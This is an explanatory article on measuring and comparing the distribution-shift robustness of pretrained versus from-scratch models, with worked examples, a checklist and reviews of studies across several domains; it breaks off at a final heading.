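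In a closer comparison, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the training tweets before a new probe was fitted to the 300 test tweets. The probe scored 84.7%, slightly below the 86.3% without fine-tuning. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, so it is only weak evidence that fine-tuning damaged the features.

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) show more clearly that features can differ between domains and still work well in both. They studied contrastive pretraining, which teaches an encoder to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to unrelated images. They pretrained on unlabelled images from two domains, such as sketches and photographs, fine-tuned on labelled images from one, and tested on the other.

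On DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles, a classifier that told the domains apart had 7.5% error with contrastively pretrained features and 13.6% with features from DANN, the method designed to make domains hard to distinguish. These errors correspond to proxy A-distances of about 1.70 and 1.45. The pretrained features therefore differed more between domains, yet contrastive pretraining matched or beat strong domain adaptation methods in accuracy on the new domain.

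Suppose one feature is +1 for clocks and −1 for butterflies, and another is +1 for sketches and −1 for photographs. The second feature identifies the domain perfectly, but it has the same value for every sketch, so it doesn't help a classifier trained on sketches tell clocks from butterflies. That classifier can rely on the first feature and label every photograph correctly. Shen and colleagues found evidence that contrastively pretrained networks represent class and domain in roughly separate directions.

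Pretrained features do not reflect every visible difference between images. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) used two ImageNet-trained networks to compare the features of new images with the average features of a set of images. Turkish roads were further from the Indian-road average than other Indian roads were, but sleeping and standing cats were about equally close to the sleeping-cat average. Whether a network appears stable therefore depends partly on which change researchers test.

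### Why raw distances from two networks can't be compared

Like the Fréchet distance, the representation shift R depends on the arbitrary scale of a network's features. Kvinge and colleagues point out that multiplying a network's features by 10 and dividing its last layer's weights by 10 changes none of its predictions. This rescaling makes R 10 times larger, so comparing raw values of R across separately trained networks is risky, even when they share an architecture.

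Straight-line distance also depends on the number of features. If every feature moves by 1, the distance is about 22.6 for a network with 512 features and 45.3 for one with 2,048. R averages over features, which removes this effect but not the difference in scale.

A network can also have a small feature shift because its features depend little on its input. For example, a network that gives every image the same features has a shift of zero but can't classify anything. Kvinge and colleagues found that the final probabilities of untrained networks changed less under rotation than those of trained networks, and they suspect that the untrained networks were insensitive to their inputs.

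Memorisation causes the opposite problem. Suppose a network has memorised its training images, and a feature has the value 5 on all of them but 3 on new images, whether from the same hospital or a second one. The distance between the training images and the second hospital's images is 2, but none of it comes from the change of hospital. Comparing held-out images from the first hospital with images from the second gives the correct distance, zero.

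### A fair test

A fair test would compare networks that differ only in their starting weights, and would go as follows:

1. **Train matched networks.** Use one architecture and the same task data, with several random seeds for each kind of starting weights. Train both kinds until they stop improving, and choose their settings by the same validation rule. From-scratch networks may need much longer. Mathis and colleagues gave theirs 180,000 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the pretrained ones.
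2. **Measure the shift on held-out data.** Take features from the same layer of every network, and compute the distance between held-out in-distribution images and the OOD test images. Report the distance between training and held-out in-distribution images separately, as a check for memorisation. The validation split needs its own comparison if it comes from a different source.
3. **Divide by a reference distance.** Divide the distance to the OOD data by the average distance between random halves of the held-out in-distribution data, keeping any groups whole.
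4. **Add a fixed outside encoder.** Run the same comparisons with an encoder that is not one of the networks under test and has not trained on the task data.
5. **Report accuracy alongside the distances.** Give each network's in-distribution and OOD accuracy, and the variation between seeds.

Dividing by the reference distance can change which network appears to shift less. Suppose the OOD data lie 6 units from the in-distribution data in a from-scratch network and 0.5 units in a pretrained one. If random halves are 2 units apart in the first network and 0.1 in the second, the relative shifts are 6/2 = 3 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. The pretrained network then has the larger relative shift despite its smaller raw distance.

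Every network must be tested on the same images and sample sizes, because sample size affects the ratio. The ratio is undefined for a network with constant features, since both distances are zero. Near-constant features can make the ratio misleading, which is one reason to report accuracy as well.

The outside encoder helps to separate a real shift from memorisation. If the training and held-out in-distribution images differ unusually in a task network's representations but not in the outside encoder's, memorisation is a likely explanation. The encoder also gives a common measure of how much the datasets differ. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) used an ImageNet-trained encoder in this way. As the researchers added more styles of picture to the training data, the Fréchet distance between that data and a test set of sketches fell, and accuracy on the sketches rose.

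Fine-tuning five networks from the same pretrained weights with different random seeds shows how much fine-tuning varies, but not how much the result would change with a new pretraining run. A general claim about pretraining would require fine-tuning from several separately pretrained networks.

Paired images would make the test more precise. If two scanners digitise the same slides, as in the example from Jahanifar and colleagues, each network's features can be compared slide by slide. The tissue is the same in both images, so any difference in the features comes from the scanning. Multiplying that difference by the last layer's weights gives the resulting change in the network's class scores.

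## How to compare accuracy losses fairly

The other two meanings of "shifting less" concern accuracy. Researchers use three measures, which can rank the same networks differently. For a model f with accuracies acc_ID(f) and acc_OOD(f) on the two test sets:

- The accuracy gap is acc_ID(f) − acc_OOD(f).
- Relative robustness is acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f), where f′ is a version of f with a change meant to make it more robust. Here that change is pretraining.
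- Effective robustness is acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)), where β(x) is the usual OOD accuracy of from-scratch models whose in-distribution accuracy is x.

### Building the baseline

To find β, researchers fit a line to the results of many models:

1. Train many models from scratch on the task data, varying the architecture, size and training time so that their accuracies cover a wide range.
2. Measure each model's in-distribution and OOD accuracy.
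3. Convert every accuracy to the probit scale.
4. Plot OOD against in-distribution accuracy and fit a straight line.
5. Find the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for the pretrained model, convert it back to a percentage and subtract it from the model's actual OOD accuracy.

The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a trend in raw accuracies often bends near the top. The probit scale stretches that region, which usually brings the points closer to a straight line.

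Suppose the line is probit(OOD) = 0.9 probit(ID) − 0.5. An ID accuracy of 75% has a probit of 0.674, so the OOD probit on the line is 0.9 × 0.674 − 0.5 = 0.107, or 54.3% accuracy. Here is a from-scratch model on that line beside three hypothetical pretrained models, with relative robustness measured against the from-scratch model.

| Model | In-distribution | OOD | Accuracy gap | OOD predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
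|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 75% | 54.3% | 20.7 | 54.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Pretrained A | 75% | 62% | 13 | 54.3% | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Pretrained B | 85% | 67% | 18 | 66.7% | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Pretrained C | 60% | 50% | 10 | 39.3% | 10.7 | −4.3 |

Model B has a smaller gap than the from-scratch model, but a from-scratch model with 85% in-distribution accuracy would have nearly the same gap. Model C has the smallest gap and the highest effective robustness, yet it is the least accurate of the four on OOD data. Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used small changes between video frames to test networks trained to resist adversarial examples. On one video collection, effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5. They conclude that a useful change should improve both measures.

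Effective robustness shows whether pretraining improves OOD accuracy by more than a general rise in accuracy would. Someone choosing a model to use should still prefer B to A.

Some studies instead report the ratio of OOD to in-distribution accuracy, which does not fully control for accuracy. On the example line, the ratio rises from 0.72 for a from-scratch model at 75% to 0.79 for one at 85%. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of image models, uses the ratio but notes that it is guaranteed to rank models in the same order as effective robustness only when their in-distribution accuracies match. As a check, the study also fitted baselines to its own 24 models, whose in-distribution accuracies were between 82.5% and 89.3%, but it describes them as too few and too close together to determine a line. A related problem arises if pretrained networks are more accurate than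 every from-scratch network, because the line then has to be extended beyond the data it was fitted to.

### The evidence for a line

Taori and colleagues developed the method on 204 models that classify ImageNet photographs, in 213 test conditions. They fitted the baseline to 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without any special technique for robustness. They used the logit scale, ln(x/(1 − x)), which is very similar to the probit. The r², which is the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

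Most robustness techniques left models close to the line on natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, but the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNet-V2, networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, while one trained on 300 million images collected by Google was 0.23 points below the line. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, some as small as 1/32 of the full set, lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

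Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the work to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of data. Their models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. Changing the settings, the training time or the amount of task data generally moved a model along the line and not off it, so training on subsets of the task data is an easy way to get more points for a baseline. These are some of their fits on the probit scale:

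| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from-scratch models | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate than from-scratch networks on both test sets but fell on the same line, so their effective robustness was about zero. On iWildCam, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of camera angles may have helped with new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead. But from-scratch networks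 fit their line only loosely on iWildCam, so a pretrained network's height above it is a rough measure of effective robustness.

*Accuracy on the Line* also offers a simple theory of why lines occur. Suppose that the examples of two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds with means μ and −μ and standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

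Now suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + κΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies σ by γ. The probit of the OOD accuracy becomes

(α/γ) m + κ θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. The last term is therefore close to zero, and all such classifiers lie near a line of slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 84.1% in-distribution accuracy should have about 75.8% OOD. Pretraining data may contain information about Δ, which could put a pretrained model above the line. The theory is only a sketch, and its line has no intercept, so it can't produce the −0.5 in the example above.

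Controlling for in-distribution accuracy can change a study's conclusion. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually increasing image changes, larger models lost less accuracy. In one model family, however, the correlation between size and out-of-distribution accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, so size alone did not explain the advantage.

### Where the line is weak, bent or slopes downward

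On the Dutch tumour data, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital, and averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the spread, so an effective robustness of five points would mean little there. It seems better to compare pretrained and from-scratch versions of the same network directly, over many random seeds.

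The linear fit was also weak (R² of 0.44) when they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images. As their theory predicts, the fit was much stronger (R² of 0.93) when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Because a single straight line would fit this pattern badly, Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above the point where the trend bends.

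Checking for a line normally requires OOD labels, but *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a check that does not. It measures how often pairs of models give the same prediction on each test set. On the datasets studied, when accuracy followed a strong line, agreement also did, with almost the same slope and intercept. When the line for accuracy was weak, as on the tumour data and iWildCam, the line for agreement was weak too.

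A line can even slope downward. This may happen when a spurious correlation reverses, since models that rely on it more do better in-distribution and worse OOD. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found downward slopes on the tumour data and on four of five other datasets. For the tumour data, they took ten trained networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained the last layer of each network ten times and saved a version after each of ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The pattern vanished when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions from the final pass, so an ordinary scatter plot of finished models could easily fail to show it.

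Even when models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do better on a whole OOD test set, they can tend to do worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. Across the models, in-distribution and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched the 71,433 OOD images for a subset on which the correlation was as low as possible, and found one of 55,000 images on which it was −0.60.

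They used separate models for the search and the final test, and random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, so the result is not just an accident of the models used in the search. But they selected the images to produce this result, and hospitals may never receive that particular mix. In PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, they found a clearly negative correlation only in much smaller subsets, of about 6% to 8% of the images.

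Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with a strong upward line can't test whether a model avoids spurious correlations, because it evidently lacks shifts that make those correlations harmful. If so, a pretrained model that looks robust on such a benchmark may still rely on spurious correlations.

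### Models with different training data

Effective robustness assumes that the in-distribution test set matches the training data of every model, which is false when models train on different datasets. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, used ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test set to compare models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when held-out YFCC images were used instead. Each group scored lower on the other group's data, which lowered its predicted OOD accuracy and made its actual OOD accuracy look better than expected.

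Their solution is to control for both in-distribution accuracies, x and y, by fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b.

They applied this to models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. Averaged over four OOD test sets, these models had an effective robustness of 5.96 points when ImageNet was the only in-distribution test set, and 0.00 when both were used. The same correction applies to the high effective robustness that earlier studies reported for CLIP.

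The average fell to zero for the models that Shi and colleagues used to fit the plane, which the fit itself could explain. But it also fell, from 22.6 points to 1.3, for downloaded LAION models that they had not used in the fit. The correction was less complete on ImageNet-R, where the average for those models was still 7.5 points.

The method requires a test set that matches each model's training data, which is impossible when the data are secret. Controlling for accuracy on the pretraining data may also remove the benefit that a user cares about, if pretraining helps because its data are broader than the task data. A hospital may want to know whether a pretrained network will do better at other hospitals than a from-scratch network that is equally accurate on the hospital's own patients. To match the networks' accuracy, it needs only the task's own test set. Two in-distribution test sets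 are more useful for finding out whether the pretrained network has learned something general or has only seen more kinds of data.

### Variation between training runs

Two networks with the same design and training data will differ slightly in accuracy if their random seeds differ, and the differences tend to be larger under distribution shift. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with identical settings. Their validation accuracy averaged 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.118 percentage points.

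Most of that variation is luck on particular images. Two equally good networks make different mistakes, so one of them will usually score higher on a finite test set. To estimate how much the networks really differ, Jordan subtracted the variance that would arise if their errors on different images were independent. For n images, the remaining variance is approximately

Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σᵢ Var(eᵢ),

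where eᵢ is 1 if a network misclassifies image i and 0 otherwise, and each variance is taken across training runs. The resulting standard deviation is what one would see on an unlimited supply of similar images:

| Test set | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.181 points |
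| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The standard deviation for sketches is more than seven times that for the validation set. Suppose pretrained and from-scratch networks both vary this much, and someone trains one of each. Even if pretraining has no effect, the difference between their accuracies on sketches has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.257, or 0.36 points, so a difference of half a point would be unremarkable. The variation can be far larger on small datasets. On the Dutch tumour data, Koh and colleagues found a standard deviation of about six points, so even the averages of ten runs of each kind could differ by five points by chance.

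The accuracy of pretrained networks can also vary a lot between fine-tuning runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a pretrained language model, 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The estimated standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, even though the test data had not been deliberately shifted.

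### A checklist for comparing pretrained and from-scratch networks

- Match the networks as in the test for feature shift, with one architecture, the same task data and splits, the same validation rule, and enough training for both. If the baseline includes models trained on subsets, draw the subsets at random.
- Put the same effort into tuning both, with the same number of settings tried. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for new domains. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes much of those methods' earlier apparent advantage to inconsistent evaluation.
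- Train several networks of each kind with different seeds, and report the average and the spread. Picking the best run is usually pointless. In Jordan's experiments on CIFAR-10, the best quarter of fully trained networks on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.
- Give confidence intervals for the differences. With 10,000 independent test images, an accuracy of 67% is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, so model B's effective robustness of 0.3 could well be zero. If the images come in groups, resample whole cameras or hospitals when calculating the interval. The baseline needs an interval as well, which Taori and colleagues obtained by refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples.
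- Report in-distribution and OOD accuracy alongside any measure calculated from them, and show the scatter plot behind the baseline.
- Report the worst group as well as the average. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), two detectors of fake news had average accuracies of 91.58% and 91.63%, but in their worst subject areas they scored 86.96% and 89.66%. Give the size of each group too, because a tiny group makes this figure unreliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* warns that when a validation set has only two examples from a minority group, a long search for good settings may pick a model that got both right by chance.

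## What comparisons of pretrained and from-scratch models have found

Few published comparisons follow the whole checklist. Some use the same architecture with and without pretraining but report only OOD accuracy. Others report accuracy gaps for models that differ in much more than pretraining. The setup of each comparison therefore matters as much as its main result.

### Early work on images

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch for long enough located objects in photographs as well as ones pretrained on ImageNet did, even with a tenth of the task data. This cast doubt on the value of ImageNet pretraining. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pretraining can make a network more reliable even when it leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

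One study pretrained Wide ResNets, a type of image network, on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. It compared them with networks of the same architecture trained from scratch on CIFAR-10.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Measure | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Accuracy | 45.8% | 57.4% |
| Wrong labels in training | Error, averaged over noise levels | 28.7% | 15.9% |
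| Very uneven class sizes in training | Error | 23.7% | 8.0% |
| Reliability of predicted probabilities | Calibration error | 6.4% | 2.9% |

In the first row, both networks were trained on adversarial images, and their accuracy on unaltered images was almost the same (87.3% from scratch, 87.1% with pretraining). In a check on smaller networks, removing the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data lowered adversarial accuracy by only about one point, so pretraining on related classes does not explain the advantage.

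None of these tests measures accuracy on naturally shifted images. The test with uneven classes comes closest because it involves a label shift, but the uneven training sets are also smaller, and pretraining usually helps when data are scarce. In the test with wrong labels, part of the benefit of pretraining may come from shorter training rather than better features. The from-scratch networks trained for 100 passes through the data and the pretrained ones for 10, and Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika show that long training makes a network memorise wrong labels.

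### Language models and the architecture problem

The 2020 language study by Hendrycks and colleagues tested 13 models on natural shifts, using seven datasets. In one test, models trained to judge critics' film reviews were tested on reviews by the public. In another, models trained on reviews of one type of restaurant were tested on reviews of another type. Pretrained transformers often had smaller accuracy gaps than older models. BERT Base, trained on telephone conversations to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The most extreme case was sentence similarity, where an LSTM lost over 35% and RoBERTa lost nothing.

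This comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, while the older models were LSTMs, convolutional networks and simple averages of word vectors. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train a transformer from scratch, so the architecture could account for some or all of the difference.

Most of the older models were also partly pretrained. They represented words with word2vec or GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers already learned from large collections of text. The study therefore mostly compares pretraining a whole network with pretraining only its word vectors. The amount of text alone can't explain why BERT did better, because GloVe's collection had about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT's had about 3 billion.

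Two of the study's other results are more informative. On one set of film reviews, the models had similar in-distribution accuracy but different OOD accuracy, and the pretrained transformers did best. That suggests some effective robustness, although the models also differed in architecture. RoBERTa was also more robust than BERT Large. The two have similar architectures, but RoBERTa was pretrained on more data, which is one of the largest differences between them. Making BERT larger did not shrink the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. In Verma's ISOT audit, DistilBERT did worse than a linear model on new topics. This is evidence against a robustness benefit from pretraining, but those two models also differ in architecture.

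Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, tested ten of the same models on noisy data. They flipped the labels of some training reviews from positive to negative or the reverse, and left the evaluation data alone. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | No labels flipped | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9% | 88.7% |
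| BERT Large | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.4% | 80.4% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3% | 82.9% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 90.8% | 72.9% |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8% | 80.5% |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that pretrained transformers are less robust to noise than LSTMs. The LSTM did lose less accuracy, but with 30% of the labels flipped, the two large transformers were still more accurate. This is hard to see in the paper's summary, which gives transformers as a group an accuracy of 80.4%. That is BERT Base's score, and the three transformers in the table average 85.7%.

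The paper's robustness score is also flawed because it ignores how accurate a model is overall. It divides the change in the percentage of flipped labels by the resulting change in accuracy. When flipped labels rise from 0% to 30%, the sum of word2vec vectors scores about 130 (30/0.23) and RoBERTa about 4.8 (30/6.2), although RoBERTa is eight percentage points more accurate on the noisy data.

Flipping training labels creates a concept shift, so the experiment is poor evidence of how a model copes with unfamiliar text. The finding also conflicts with the 2019 image experiments, where pretraining helped models tolerate wrong labels. Those experiments are better evidence about pretraining because they kept the architecture fixed.

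### Broad studies of image classifiers

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, including ImageNet pretraining. They used six datasets in which each image has known attributes, such as an object's shape and colour. This let them create three kinds of shift: a spurious correlation between an attribute and the label, attribute values that were rare in training, and attribute values that were missing from training.

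They compared the pretrained networks with ResNets of the same size, on the same task data and over five random seeds, and measured accuracy on the shifted test set. Pretraining was consistently the best method when some attribute values were rare and one of the best when some were missing. It also helped when a correlation changed, but a method that generated new training images with altered attributes did better.

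Most of this benefit came from four datasets of simple objects, three of them computer-generated. On the Dutch tumour data and iWildCam, pretraining was not among the best methods and did not reliably help. Wiles and colleagues still recommend pretraining in general, but the tumour results give hospitals reason to hesitate before relying on it.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended this approach to combinations of shifts, such as an unfamiliar colour together with a misleading correlation. They trained each architecture with and without ImageNet pretraining. Here are the average OOD accuracies on five datasets whose shifts they controlled, and on three real-world ones (iWildCam, satellite images and the tumour data):

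| Architecture | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ResNet50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| ResNet101 | 57.0% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 67.5% |
| Vision transformer | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |

The gains are large, and pretraining also improved every robustness method that Jeon and colleagues tried. But these figures don't show that pretrained networks lose less accuracy under shift. The larger from-scratch ResNets did worse than the smaller ones, which suggests that they had too little data to train well. This may have lowered their in-distribution accuracy too.

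The two studies seem to disagree about real-world data. In one, pretraining raised ResNet50's accuracy by an average of 15 points over three datasets. If the whole gain had come from the satellite images, accuracy on them would have had to rise by about 46 points. Pretraining therefore probably also helped on the tumour data or iWildCam, where Wiles and colleagues saw no reliable benefit with the same architecture. The reason for the disagreement isn't clear. Differences in tuning may be part of it, and results on the tumour data vary a lot between training runs.

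Jeon and colleagues also tested seven image-and-text models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, without training them on the tasks. These models averaged 32.2% on the real-world datasets, well below the 51.0% average for the from-scratch networks in the table. On the tumour data, CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. So a model trained on an enormous amount of data can still do worse than a small network trained on the task.

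The choice of pretrained model matters too. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) compared seven pretrained models on five image datasets. With a suitable pretrained model, ordinary training plus data augmentation (random changes to the training images) was a very strong baseline.

### Radiology

In the radiology project *nnFoundation*, one of the largest tests so far, researchers pretrained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 2.1 million 3D scans from 125 sources. They hid parts of each scan and trained the networks to fill them in, a method called masked autoencoding that needs no labels.

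To test robustness, they used seven pairs of datasets. For each pair, they fine-tuned each network to outline structures in one dataset and tested it on the other, which came from different sites, scanners and patients. The convolutional network follows the design of nnU-Net, which radiology researchers normally train from scratch, so its architecture is close to that of the from-scratch network. Merlin and CURIA, in the table below, are earlier pretrained radiology models. Scores are in Dice points, and the from-scratch network's in-distribution score and loss are derived from the other two figures.

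| Network | In-distribution | OOD | Loss | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nnFoundation*, convolutional | 84.4 | 74.9 | 9.5 | 88.8% |
| From scratch | about 80.5 | 70.4 | about 10.1 | 87.4% |
| Merlin | 81.4 | 70.5 | 10.9 | 86.7% |
| CURIA | 71.7 | 62.7 | 9.0 | 87.5% |

Pretraining reduced the drop in score at a new site by only about 0.6 points. This is weak evidence that the pretrained network loses less there, especially with only seven pairs. CURIA has the smallest drop but also the worst out-of-distribution score. Merlin, although pretrained, does no better than from-scratch training at a new site.

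An in-distribution result from the same project shows that differences in architecture can distort such comparisons. Some scans have much coarser detail in one direction than in the others, and nnU-Net adapts the network's layers to this. On one set of pancreas scans, a network with a fixed design scored 56.5 points from scratch and 61.8 with pretraining, while an adapted network scored 63.7 from scratch and 67.0 with pretraining. Pretraining helped both networks, but comparing the fixed pretrained network with the adapted from-scratch one would have made pretraining look harmful.

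Pretraining sometimes does harm. When the task was to classify whole scans, it improved the vision transformer by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale but made the convolutional network worse than one trained from scratch. The researchers suspect that learning to fill in missing parts doesn't teach a convolutional network to summarise a whole scan. These results are also in-distribution, but they suggest that whether pretraining helps depends on the task and the architecture, even without a shift.

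### Calibration under shift

A hospital may care about a network's confidence as well as its accuracy. If a network is 95% sure that a patch is normal, a pathologist may not check it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

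where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose half the predictions have an average confidence of 95% but are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time. The ECE is then 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new hospitals, new scanners and new wildlife cameras. They trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five pretrained models, depending on the task. The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated, both in-distribution and under shift, with every calibration method tested.

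The pretrained and from-scratch models did not use the same architectures. Roschewitz and colleagues checked whether the pretrained models did better just because they were larger, and concluded that pretraining was responsible, but their check does not rule out every other difference in design. The 2019 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues support the same conclusion with matched networks, but only on unshifted images.

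Pretrained models still benefited from other calibration methods. One of these, temperature scaling, divides a classifier's scores by a constant chosen on validation data, which changes its confidence but not its predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it worked better under shift when they added unrelated photographs of textures to the validation data, about one for every ten ordinary images. Adding the photographs helped the fine-tuned models too, but often made in-distribution calibration worse.

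The fine-tuned models' better calibration under shift doesn't imply that their calibration deteriorates less, because they were also better calibrated to begin with. Similarly, higher out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't imply a smaller drop in accuracy.

### Tabular models

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models on three TableShift tasks: predicting whether people repay a loan, whether children have high blood lead levels, and whether people vote. The models' ROC-AUC (the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one) was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on the OOD test than on the in-distribution test. Models that did better in-distribution generally did better OOD, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older tabular models.

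Loza and colleagues conclude that these models have no inherent robustness to shift. Their results show that pretraining does not eliminate the loss in performance under shift, but without a from-scratch baseline the study can't determine whether pretraining reduces it. A natural baseline is hard to find because these models learn during pretraining to use a training table as context, so a version with random weights would be useless. Comparing them with decision trees trained on each table would be practical, but the two differ in their whole method as well as in pretraining.

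The study also compares models by type of pretraining data. Those it classes as pretrained on real tables had the highest OOD scores but also the largest average gap, 0.019, compared with 0.012 for models pretrained on synthetic tables. I don't put much weight on this comparison, because the paper puts Google's TabFM in the real-data group but elsewhere describes its training data as synthetic.

Another weakness of the loan task is that its in-distribution test set has only 278 rows. An ROC-AUC around 0.72 therefore has a standard error of about 0.03, even if the classes are balanced. That error is as large as many of the gaps in the study.

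### Robot control

In *HEX*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system to control humanoid robots and compared versions with and without pretraining on recorded robot movements. The pretraining data had over 12 million frames from seven types of humanoid robot. Both versions had the same architecture and learned the task from the same demonstrations.

In one task, the robot had to pick up a toy, turn, walk to a cart and put the toy in its basket. With the cart in new positions, the robot succeeded in 6 of 15 trials (40.0%) without pretraining and 11 of 15 (73.3%) with it. With an unfamiliar toy, it succeeded in 0 of 15 trials without pretraining and 10 of 15 (66.7%) with it. If pretraining had no effect, a difference as large as the one for the new cart positions would arise by chance about one time in seven. The difference for the unfamiliar toy is very unlikely to be due to chance.

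It is less clear whether pretraining reduced the loss from shift or improved the robot's performance in general. On one familiar task, the two versions succeeded in 11 and 10 of 12 trials, though the pretrained version learned faster. On another, moving a basket from a bed to a table, full pretraining raised the success rate from 53.3% to 86.7% without any deliberate shift. A higher success rate with new toys could partly reflect the same general improvement.

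The basket task also showed that pretraining can do harm. Success fell from 53.3% without pretraining to zero when Bai and colleagues used only 10% to 20% of the pretraining data, and to 40.0% when they used half. The source of the data mattered too. Pretraining on recordings from one outside robot, the Unitree G1, gave 80.0% success, while recordings from three other sources gave zero. Bai and colleagues suggest that too little or too narrow pretraining teaches the system habits that are hard to unlearn.

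### Why large language models rarely have a from-scratch counterpart

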